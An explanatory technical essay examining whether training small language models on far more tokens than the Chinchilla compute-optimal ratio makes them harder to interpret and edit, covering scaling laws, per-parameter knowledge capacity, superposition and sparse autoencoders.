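# Does training far past compute-optimal make language models harder to interpret and edit?

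## What overtraining is, and what "harder to interpret and edit" can mean

Overtraining a language model means training it on more text than is optimal for the computing power spent. Developers now routinely overtrain small models, in extreme cases on thousands of times as much text as the usual rule recommends. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, while model editing researchers try to change one thing a model has learned, such as an outdated fact, without changing anything else. Many of the standard tools in both fields were developed when the best-known models were much less heavily trained, and there is a plausible argument that the extra training makes models harder to interpret and edit.

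Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The numbers that pass through the layers are called activations, and they depend on the text. The layers multiply the activations by weights, also called parameters, which are the same for every text. Training sets the weights, and an edit changes them.

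During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. The loss measures its error, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Developers usually start with a high learning rate and lower it toward the end of the run. This is called learning-rate decay, and it complicates much of the evidence on overtraining.

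### The compute-optimal rule

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so at a fixed budget doubling one means halving the other. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and plotted final loss against size. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too few tokens.

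Another of their methods fits a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can get below, the A term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the B term is the loss added by having finite text. Minimising the total at fixed compute C gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best token count that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and the ratio between them stays roughly constant. All three methods gave results close to this. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times larger and used the same compute. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb.

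The figure of 20 has held up reasonably well. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, found roughly 20 again on a different collection of text, the Pile. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), it also holds under three different ways of counting the original models' parameters. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts the best ratio at 10 to 12, based on over 500 models and newer, more heavily filtered web text. *Skaling* (2026) disputes that the best ratio is constant, because in its data the ratio falls as compute grows. So 20 is best treated as a convention, and a factor of two either way makes little difference next to the ratios developers actually use.

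### Why developers exceed it

The rule minimises training compute but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training uses 6ND FLOPs once, but the trained model uses about 2N FLOPs for every token it processes, an amount that depends only on the model's size.

Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same compute could have trained a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, close to Chinchilla's size and token count. The larger model should have had lower loss, but it would have needed nearly ten times as much compute to generate each token. Sometimes model size also has a strict limit, as when a model has to fit in a phone's memory.

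*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to repeated attempts at a task. Every model gets the same amount of compute for answering, equal to one forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model, so a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten tries. If one correct try is enough, the compute-optimal amount of training data is far above 20 tokens per parameter on all eight tasks tested. The fits come from models below a billion parameters, so the exact optimum for larger models is an extrapolation, but there is little doubt that it also shifts toward more tokens per parameter.

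Overtraining differs from overfitting. A model overfits when it learns the particulars of its training text at the expense of the general pattern, so its loss on unseen text rises. An overtrained model normally keeps improving on unseen text, but by less than a larger model would have with the same compute. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, the blogger Giles Thomas trained one GPT-2-style model on the recommended 3.2 billion tokens and another on twice as many. Loss on held-back text fell from 3.419 to 3.325. Two passes over the same 3.2 billion tokens did almost as well, at 3.326. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that the benchmark scores of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, kept rising up to 3 trillion tokens. The worry about overtraining is therefore about how the extra training changes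 a model's internals, even as its performance improves.

### Tokens per parameter in practice

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected figures for 257 base models whose developers state both parameter and training token counts. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 training tokens per parameter for models with fewer than a billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Small models are by far the most overtrained, as expected from the cost argument.

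Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is about 94 times the recommended 20. Pythia-70M, a very small model often used in earlier interpretability work, was trained on 299.9 billion tokens, or about 4,300 per parameter, which is 214 times the recommended amount.

Springer and colleagues give 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 7B, but the table uses the 2 trillion reported in Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2. GPT-J's count is an estimate from its compute. Dey and colleagues list GPT-J at 6.1 billion parameters and 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, and Pythia-6.9B at 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs for 299.9 billion tokens. At the same FLOPs per parameter per token, GPT-J's compute would cover about 410 billion tokens. GPT-2's count is the least certain. Thomas estimates that its training text came to about 10 billion tokens and that OpenAI may have gone over it some 42 times, but he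 calls these numbers shaky. For the newer models, the table uses the developers' own figures, from Hugging Face's model card for SmolLM3 and Liquid AI's pages for *LFM2.5-2.6B* and *LFM2.5-350M*.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | 124 million | 10 billion per pass, perhaps 42 passes (estimate) | 80 for one pass, 3,400 for 42 | 4 to 170 |
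| GPT-J | 2021 | 6.1 billion | about 410 billion (estimate) | about 70 | 3 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| Pythia-70M | 2023 | 70 million | 299.9 billion | 4,300 | 214 |
| Pythia-12B | 2023 | 12 billion | 299.9 billion | 25 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 187 |
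| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2026 | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 12,600 | 630 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 4,000 |

The table shows that older models are not always closer to compute-optimal than newer ones. Pythia-70M was trained on more than twice as many tokens per parameter as Llama 3 8B. GPT-2 small may also have exceeded Llama 3 8B's ratio, if OpenAI really did make about 42 passes over its text. The large models of the same period had much lower ratios. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. An interpretability method that works on Pythia-70M has already worked on a heavily overtrained model, so anyone who blames overtraining for the method's failure on a modern model has to explain why it did not also fail on Pythia-70M.

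The ratio of tokens to parameters may be the wrong measure. Llama 3 8B was trained on fifty times as much text as Pythia-70M, and a 70-million-parameter model may be too weak to have learned the kind of thing that is hard to find. The ratio also counts repeated text in full, though forty-two passes over the same 10 billion tokens give a model many chances to memorise the same facts without adding new ones. Still, the argument that overtraining crowds a model's weights is about how much text each weight has to absorb, so tokens per parameter is the natural measure to start from.

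### Three complaints in one word

"Harder to interpret and edit" covers at least three different complaints. Suppose a model has learned that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.

The fact may be **hard to find**. A researcher might look for the layers that supply the answer, or for a feature (a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations), and find nothing clear. Yet a few steps of further training on the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" might change the model's answer and leave every other answer intact, without anyone knowing where the fact was.

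The fact may be **hard to change**. Suppose the researcher can read "Warsaw" from a middle layer's activations whenever Curie's name appears. She edits that layer's weights, but the model still answers Warsaw because later layers hold the same information and restore it. Or the model answers Kraków to the exact question used in the edit, but Warsaw to every paraphrase. In both cases the edit fails, even though the fact was easy to find and nothing else broke.

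It may also be possible to change the fact **only with damage**. The researcher finds the right layer and changes it, and the model answers Kraków however the question is phrased. But it now also answers Kraków instead of Warsaw for other people, or writes slightly worse French.

These complaints call for different measurements. Testing whether a tool recovers clean features doesn't show whether an edit holds, and edits can have a high success rate yet do a great deal of damage that goes unnoticed if nobody checks the neighbouring facts. Published claims with "harder" in the title need the same caution. Springer and colleagues describe catastrophic overtraining, in which a longer-trained model ends up worse after further training than a shorter-trained one. This is a finding about damage, and it doesn't establish whether anything in the model had become difficult to find.

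### The argument under test

The case for thinking that overtraining causes these problems goes roughly as follows.

1. Longer training makes a model store more knowledge per parameter.
2. Denser storage means more overlap. With more features and facts than it has separate directions for, the model has to let them share (superposition, in the field's term).
3. Overlap hides features, because any one reading of the activations picks up several features at once.
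4. Overlap makes changes spill over, because the weights that carry one fact also carry others.

If all of these hold, heavily trained models are harder to interpret, by premise 3, and harder to edit cleanly, by premise 4.

Each step of this argument can fail. Premise 1 does not imply that knowledge grows in proportion to training text. In the loss formula, with N fixed, more text shrinks only the B term, with diminishing returns, so 94 times the tokens will not mean anything like 94 times the knowledge. A model that has run out of capacity might also drop rare facts to store common ones, in which case longer training would change what it stores but not how much. Premise 2 assumes that features stay equally well organized as the model stores more. Longer training could instead separate features into cleaner directions, making the model easier to read even as it becomes denser.

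Premises 3 and 4 do not depend on each other. A good enough tool might separate overlapping features, which would make the model easier to interpret but no easier to edit. An editing method might also find a weight change that alters one fact without affecting its neighbours, even though they overlap.

The argument has two gaps even if every premise is true. First, it doesn't explain why facts would be hard to change. That would take a further premise, for instance that a model that is trained on a fact thousands of times ends up storing several copies of it. Second, the conclusion could be right for a different reason. The way the learning rate falls might make weights more fragile late in training, even if overlap plays no part. Editing would then get harder, but the proposed explanation and any remedy based on it would be wrong.

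### Three ways to compare, and what confounds each

Testing any of this requires comparing a model trained on more text with one trained on less. Researchers make this comparison in three ways.

A **same-run comparison** compares early and late checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one training run. The checkpoints share an architecture and starting weights, and if the developer has published them, no new training is needed. The weakness is that they differ in how far the learning rate has decayed as well as in the number of training tokens, because an early checkpoint comes from the middle of the schedule and the final one from the end. Hoffmann and colleagues found this problem in earlier work on scaling. If a schedule is meant to last 130 billion tokens, a checkpoint from well before the end has a higher loss than a model whose schedule finished at that point. They argue that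 this misled earlier researchers into recommending models that were too large. Springer and colleagues acknowledge the same confound in their tests on public checkpoints. The training text can also change during a run. SmolLM3's developers used a staged curriculum of web pages, code, mathematics and reasoning, so its late checkpoints have been trained on different text as well as more of it.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule partly solves this problem. It keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, so researchers can branch off at any point and give each branch its own decay. Huang and colleagues did this, and in seven cases where they checked branches against separately tuned runs, the losses agreed to within 0.0012.

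A **matched-run comparison** uses models trained separately, with the token budget as the only intended difference. This is the best design for testing whether the number of tokens is the cause, but it takes a lot of compute, which is why the models are tiny. Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in every run. For the paper's main model, with 30 million parameters, these budgets work out to 133 to about 4,270 tokens per parameter. Even the smallest budget overtrains this model, so the experiment has no compute-optimal baseline.

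Even with matched runs, an experimenter can't vary the number of training tokens and keep everything else constant, because the best settings for a long run differ from those for a short one. Huang and colleagues, for example, adjust weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) according to tokens per parameter. Keeping the settings fixed leaves at least one run badly tuned, while tuning each run makes the settings vary along with the tokens.

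Size and overtraining can also vary together within a model family. Every Pythia model saw the same 299.9 billion tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters rises from 25 in the 12-billion-parameter model to 4,300 in the 70-million-parameter one. If features look different in the small Pythia models, the cause may be size, overtraining, or both, and we can't tell which from the Pythia family alone.

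A **cross-generation comparison** takes released models from different years, such as GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Their ratios of training tokens to parameters differ by a factor of nearly 30, but their training text, tokenizers and details of their architecture differ too. The newest small models differ in even more ways. SmolLM3 had an extra stage of training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text. In LFM2.5-2.6B, 22 of the 30 layers replace attention with short convolutions, which mix only nearby tokens. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* learned part of its behaviour by imitating the 350-million-parameter model. If an editing method works on GPT-J and fails on one of these models, the token count is only one of many possible causes. Knowing that the method fails may be enough for a practitioner who has to edit the newer model, but the failure is poor evidence that training the same model for less time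 would have helped.

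## Does longer training pack knowledge more densely and with more overlap?

The argument's first two premises are that longer training makes a model store more knowledge per parameter, and that denser storage makes features overlap more. Researchers have measured knowledge per parameter, a property of the weights, fairly directly. They have much less evidence about overlap, which is a property of the activations.

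### How much a parameter can store

To count the bits of knowledge in a model, a researcher has to know how much information the facts contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore used facts about invented people. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random and put them into English sentences. With 200 equally likely cities, a birth city contains log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and a birth date, with 67,200 possibilities, contains 16 bits. All the attributes together come to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

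They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. From each model's loss on the names and attributes, they computed how many bits it must have stored. For a person's city, they counted the full 7.6 bits if the model gave the right city a probability of 1, and none if it gave all 200 cities equal probability.

When training presented each fact 1,000 times, usually in different words, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, the best models stored a little over 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made almost no difference. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

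The training settings allow a rough conversion from exposures to tokens per parameter. In the largest run with 1,000 exposures, on 10 million people, the model trained for about a million steps with 1,536 windows of 512 tokens per step, or roughly 790 billion tokens. The biographies contained about 520 million bits including the names, so a model storing 2 bits per parameter needs about 260 million parameters, which gives about 3,000 tokens per parameter. The same calculation for 100 exposures and 1 bit per parameter gives about 150. So on clean text containing only facts, twenty times as many tokens per parameter roughly doubled the knowledge per parameter. Each run had its own learning-rate decay, which makes this close to a matched-run comparison, although Allen-Zhu and Li also changed the batch size and weight decay.

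Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. The higher the probability a model gives a token, the fewer bits are needed to encode that token using the model, from 11 bits at a probability of 1 in 2,048 to 1 bit at a probability of one half. The amount memorised is the total information in the sequences minus the bits needed to encode them using the model.

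Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. On the largest datasets, the models had not reached this limit when training stopped, and Morris and colleagues expect that more passes over the data would have brought them closer. This fits the biography result, where models also needed a lot of repetition to reach capacity.

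The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits probably differ because the experiments count different things. A model trained on biographies has to use some of its weights to learn English sentences, which the experiment doesn't count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as the ends of a range, 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

### Filling a billion parameters

At 2 bits each, a billion parameters hold 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, enough for about 42 million of the invented people, not counting their names. At the same rate, a 7-billion-parameter model holds 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Other estimates of capacity are much lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would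 take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Real models may well store less than 2 bits per parameter.

Extra tokens raise stored knowledge by giving the model more exposures to each fact. Suppose a fact appears once per billion training tokens. A billion-parameter model trained on the compute-optimal 20 billion tokens sees it 20 times, which is probably too few to store it reliably. With a trillion tokens, the model sees it 1,000 times. A fact a hundred times rarer would get only 10 exposures and need even longer training. As training continues, the model can store rarer facts until its total stored knowledge approaches 2 billion bits. After that, it can learn something new only by losing something old. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that training beyond 1,000 exposures may not add any capacity.

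Models take longer to reach this point when the training text is messy. In another experiment, seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than models given 100 exposures without the junk. Compared with that same baseline, they stored 3 times less after 300 exposures and only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Web text contains many one-off details like these, so a model trained on it can be far from full at a token count that would have filled it with clean data, and further training still adds knowledge.

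The information a model stores also changes as its training data grow. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity ran out. With still larger datasets, they memorised less about each passage and began to generalise. One explanation is that a model with no room left for separate examples has to store what they have in common. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B can hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so it can have memorised only a small fraction of its training text. Morris and colleagues predict that above roughly 100 tokens per parameter, a model's loss on an average passage can no longer be used to tell whether the passage was in its training data.

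Premise 1 therefore holds until a model reaches its ceiling, if "knowledge" means facts and patterns that recur in the text. Nobody knows how close Llama 3 8B is to its ceiling, because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge real web text contains.

### From stored bits to overlapping directions

A model that has stored as much knowledge as it can does not necessarily have more overlap between its features. Suppose a model already has a feature for each of 200 cities and then learns which of those cities ten million more people were born in. It needs no new city features, and it can store the links between names and cities by adjusting its weights more finely. It may need extra features to tell the names apart, but how many is unclear. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven quantities that researchers call capacity, some measuring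 the number of directions and others the amount of information, and warns against comparing them directly.

The standard account of overlap comes from a toy model that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It squeezes a list of n feature strengths, f, through a smaller number of dimensions, d, and then tries to recover the list:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here x represents the activations. Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature, so x is a sum of directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. Multiplying x by Wᵀ gives a reading for each feature, which is how far x points along that feature's direction. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between pairs of directions, and an overlap of zero means the two features don't affect each other's readings. The term b shifts each reading up or down, and the ReLU replaces negative readings with zero.

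In d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. A model with more features than dimensions must either drop some features or let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The better choice depends on how often features occur together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features stored in a single number x. Each feature is present with probability p and has strength 1 when present. The first feature adds 1 to x and the second subtracts 1. If only one is present, the sign of x shows which, and the ReLU removes the spurious negative value for the other. If both are present, they cancel and the model misses both.

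With overlap, the expected squared error is 2p², where p is the probability that each feature is present. A model that stores one feature perfectly and drops the other has an expected error of p, so overlap is better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is present 1% of the time, overlap reduces the error fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.0002. The ReLU is essential because without it, the best possible reading recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

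Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved a more general result for a simplified version of the toy model that raises each reading to an odd power instead of applying a ReLU. When that power is three, there are enough features and the inputs are very sparse, the best overlapping arrangement reduces the error in proportion to d³, compared with d for an arrangement without overlap.

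Superposition helps a model because features are sparse, and sparsity is a property of the text rather than of the training run. The original toy model was also trained on unlimited fresh data, so its results don't predict the effect of token budgets. Longer training could still plausibly increase overlap, because it gives the model enough examples to learn rarer features, and rare features add the least interference when they share dimensions with other features.

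### What overlap costs, and how it depends on width

How much two features interfere depends on how much their directions overlap. For two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 1/d. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along one axis, the overlap is the second direction's coordinate on that axis. The squares of the second direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same mean because the direction is random, so each averages 1/d. With 2,048 dimensions, a typical overlap is √(1/2,048), or about 0.022.

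A single overlap of this size hardly matters, but many features are active at once. Their overlaps are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and the noise in a reading grows with the square root of the number of active features. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, the noise is √(50/2,048), or about 0.16, and a feature with strength 1 still stands out clearly. With 200 active features, the noise doubles to 0.31 and readings become unreliable.

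In this formula, noise depends on how many features are active together, not on how many the model stores, so a model could learn a million extra features without making any one reading noisier, provided that no more features are active on a typical token. The same is roughly true if the model arranges its directions to overlap as little as possible. A bound from Shi and colleagues implies that the lowest possible mean squared overlap is about 0.5/d with twice as many features as dimensions and 0.9/d with ten times as many, and that it never exceeds 1/d. Adding features beyond the tenfold ratio would therefore raise average interference only slightly.

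Storing more features does cause more false alarms. Suppose a tool reports a feature whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. If the noise is 0.16 and roughly bell-shaped, an absent feature exceeds that threshold about 7 times in 10,000. A model with 10,000 features then produces about 7 false alarms alongside the 50 real features. A model with a million features produces about 700, far outnumbering the real ones. Longer training could hide features this way, but only if the number of features grew enormously.

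Overlap also depends on model width and weight decay. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. When overlap was strong and features had similar frequencies, both the loss and the squared overlap fell in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. With strong weight decay, the models dropped rare features and overlap mostly disappeared. Developers may adjust weight decay when they lengthen a run, as Huang and colleagues did, so two models trained for different lengths of time could differ in overlap because of weight decay alone.

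Liu and colleagues then examined the output heads of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The output head is the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and they treated each token as a feature. The mean squared overlap between token directions roughly followed 1/d, where d is the model's width, though the data were noisy and they did not fit a line. They also fitted the models' losses and found that the width-dependent part falls as d^−0.91, close to the toy model's exponent of −1.

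None of this is evidence about token count at fixed width. The vocabulary is fixed before training starts, so the number of directions in the output head can't grow during training. Random directions also follow 1/d, so a randomly initialised output head would pass the same test. Liu and colleagues note that they did not study dataset size or training steps. They add that under strong superposition, the effect of training length depends on how the angles between directions change, which their theory doesn't cover.

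The width result shows how an effect of model size can be mistaken for an effect of overtraining. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and the 70-billion-parameter version has 8,192. With 50 active features and random directions, the noise is about 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.08 in the larger one. A developer who trains a small model for longer instead of training a large one gets more interference even if the extra tokens don't affect overlap.

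*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does study training time, though again in a toy model. Without superposition, the model learns features one after another, and how fast the loss falls depends on the data. With superposition, the loss is roughly proportional to one over training time whatever the data, and it falls up to ten times faster. The theory uses superposition to explain how quickly a model learns, which doesn't imply that training for longer increases superposition.

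### Counting effective features

To measure superposition in a real model, researchers need a way to count features that they don't know in advance. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. They run many inputs through it and work out what share pᵢ of the total activation belongs to each dictionary entry. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

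F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four entries have equal shares, F is 4. If one entry has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of dimensions, d, gives the measure of superposition, so a layer with F/d = 2 has twice as many effective features as dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues checked the method on 100 toy models that represented 20 features in 5 dimensions, with different degrees of sparsity. The directions in a toy model are visible in its weights, so they could compute reference values without an autoencoder. The autoencoder estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with these values. The absolute count depends on the dictionary's size and on how strongly its training favours few active entries, so the measure is best suited to comparing models analysed with the same settings.

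The result most relevant to training length comes from a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 53. Such networks often memorise their training examples and then suddenly generalise much later, which is called grokking. The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network generalised. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network had been using many overlapping features as a lookup table and replaced them with a compact representation of the rule. Longer training reduced superposition here, which is the opposite of what premise 2 leads us to expect. But this was an exploratory test on one arithmetic task with a single simple rule, and most facts about the world, such as where Marie Curie was born, can't be deduced from a rule.

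Another of their experiments suggests that a shortage of room doesn't always cause more overlap. They trained image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading inputs, which makes the task more demanding. Networks with an easy two-way classification then used up to twice as many effective features. On ten-way tasks, some layers used as much as 60% fewer, and narrow networks used fewer even on easy tasks. A language model short of room might likewise drop features instead of packing them more tightly.

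They also applied the measure to Pythia-70M and found that an early feed-forward layer had the largest number of effective features. The count for that layer is 5,600 in the paper's text but 10,000 in a figure caption, which would be 20 times the number of dimensions. Either way, this heavily overtrained model has far more effective features than dimensions. But they compared layers only in the finished model, so the result doesn't show whether the number rose or fell during training.

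### When more data makes features cleaner

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, directly tested how the amount of data affects what a model represents. They used the toy model with 10,000 features, each present in 1 in 1,000 examples, and two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the results. They trained each model for 50,000 passes over a fixed set of examples instead of on unlimited data.

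With small datasets, the feature directions looked like a random scatter, but the training examples were evenly spaced around a circle, each with its own direction. The model had stored data points rather than features. With large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, from roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, neither pattern was clear, and the loss on new examples rose and then fell as the dataset grew. Two outside researchers reproduced the main pattern, although in one replication this intermediate range ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples.

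A researcher looking for features in the small-data models would have found nothing sensible. With more data, the model went from hundreds of overlapping directions to five, and the features became easier to find. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers who replicated the work for Henighan and colleagues, found that this switch happened once each feature had appeared about 10 times in the training set. When he repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the model stored that example and dropped one of its five features to make room. Repeated text can therefore affect what a model stores differently from fresh text, which could matter for a model like GPT-2 small.

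The toy result is about the switch from storing examples to storing features, and overtraining takes place almost entirely after that switch. A token of ordinary text contains a few bits of information that a good model can't predict, so with a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model runs out of room for separate examples at very roughly one token per parameter. Compute-optimal models are already well past that point, so the toy result isn't evidence that Llama 3 8B has cleaner features than a compute-optimal model.

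Each feature in the toy model can be scored by how much of a dimension it has to itself. The score is 1 for a feature that overlaps with no others and lower for features that share. Jermyn noticed that after models had switched to storing features, the highest scores fell as the dataset grew further, so even the best-represented features were sharing more. He called the trend puzzling and did not explain it. The trend is weak evidence for premise 2.

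### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures superposition in language models of the same size trained on different numbers of tokens. The closest results come from toy models and a network that does modular addition, and they conflict on whether longer training increases or decreases superposition. Premise 1 has good experimental support up to a ceiling, but premise 2 is a conjecture.

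The measurement looks feasible because Pythia's checkpoints from throughout training are public. A researcher could train sparse autoencoders with identical settings on early and late checkpoints and compare F/d at the same layer. Repeating the comparison on matched runs of small models, like those Springer and colleagues trained, would rule out learning-rate decay as the cause of any difference. Either study should also record how many features are active on a typical token, since the noise in a reading depends more on that number than on the total number of features.

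Longer training seems more likely to increase superposition modestly than to reduce it, because the model sees enough examples to learn rarer features. But the model can also find a more compact representation or drop features that are of little use, and it may already have so many features that adding more barely changes the average interference between them.

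## What sparse autoencoders recover as training goes on

Overlapping features make a model hard to interpret only if researchers can't separate them. Researchers usually do this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and since 2024 several groups have used SAEs to follow features through a training run. The late features they have examined are mostly more abstract than the early ones and no harder to interpret. This only weakens premise 3, that overlap hides features, because SAEs find common features far more easily than rare ones, and long training is most likely to add rare ones.

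### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like the toy model of superposition, an SAE treats each activation as a sum of a few feature directions. The researcher has the activations but knows neither the directions nor which of them are present. The SAE estimates both. In its basic form, as He, Shu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Llama Scope*, it has two steps:

f = ReLU(Vx + b)

x̂ = Wf + c

Here x is an activation. The encoder, V, turns it into a much longer list, f, with one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary, and the ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each column of the decoder, W, is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction, x̂, adds up these directions, each scaled by its entry in f. Training adjusts V, W and the offsets b and c to lower the loss:

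L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active entry in proportion to its size, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A top-k SAE drops the second term and instead keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

The *Llama Scope* SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B represent each activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, using a dictionary of about 33,000 or 131,000 entries. Around 50 entries are active on a typical token. In a sentence about Marie Curie, these might include one for physicists and one for Poland. The training loss doesn't take meaning into account, so researchers have to interpret the entries afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly.

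### Why no single score measures interpretability

Researchers usually report the average number of active entries and the variance explained, which is the share of the activation that the reconstruction captures. They also measure how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, and they often report the share of dead features, which are entries that never activate. To score an entry's interpretability, they have a language model write a label for it and then use the label to predict which new passages will activate it. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

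An SAE's reconstruction can improve without the SAE finding any new features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle, which is a single feature with two dimensions. The loss kept falling as they added entries, because each entry could cover a shorter arc. They also simulated a model with one such feature among many ordinary ones. An SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, and that one feature took up almost all the remaining entries. It is unclear whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss soon stopped falling, so using extra entries to cover the same feature would reduce it very little.

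An SAE can also reconstruct activations moderately well from the wrong features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 768-dimensional activations from known directions, with about 60 active at a time. With 3,072 directions, a top-k SAE found nearly all of them, and the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its match was 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. With 12,288 directions, the average similarity fell to 0.18, not far above the similarity expected from random directions, but the SAE still explained 40% of the variance.

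This is the best evidence for premise 3, because only the total number of features changed. The number active at once stayed at 60, so someone who already knew the directions could have read them about as well as before. The SAE failed because it had to discover the directions. But whether crowding hides features depends partly on the tool. Choi and colleagues also tried a method that works out the best entries for each activation separately, instead of estimating them in a single encoder pass. It recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 of their settings, including those where some features were much rarer than others.

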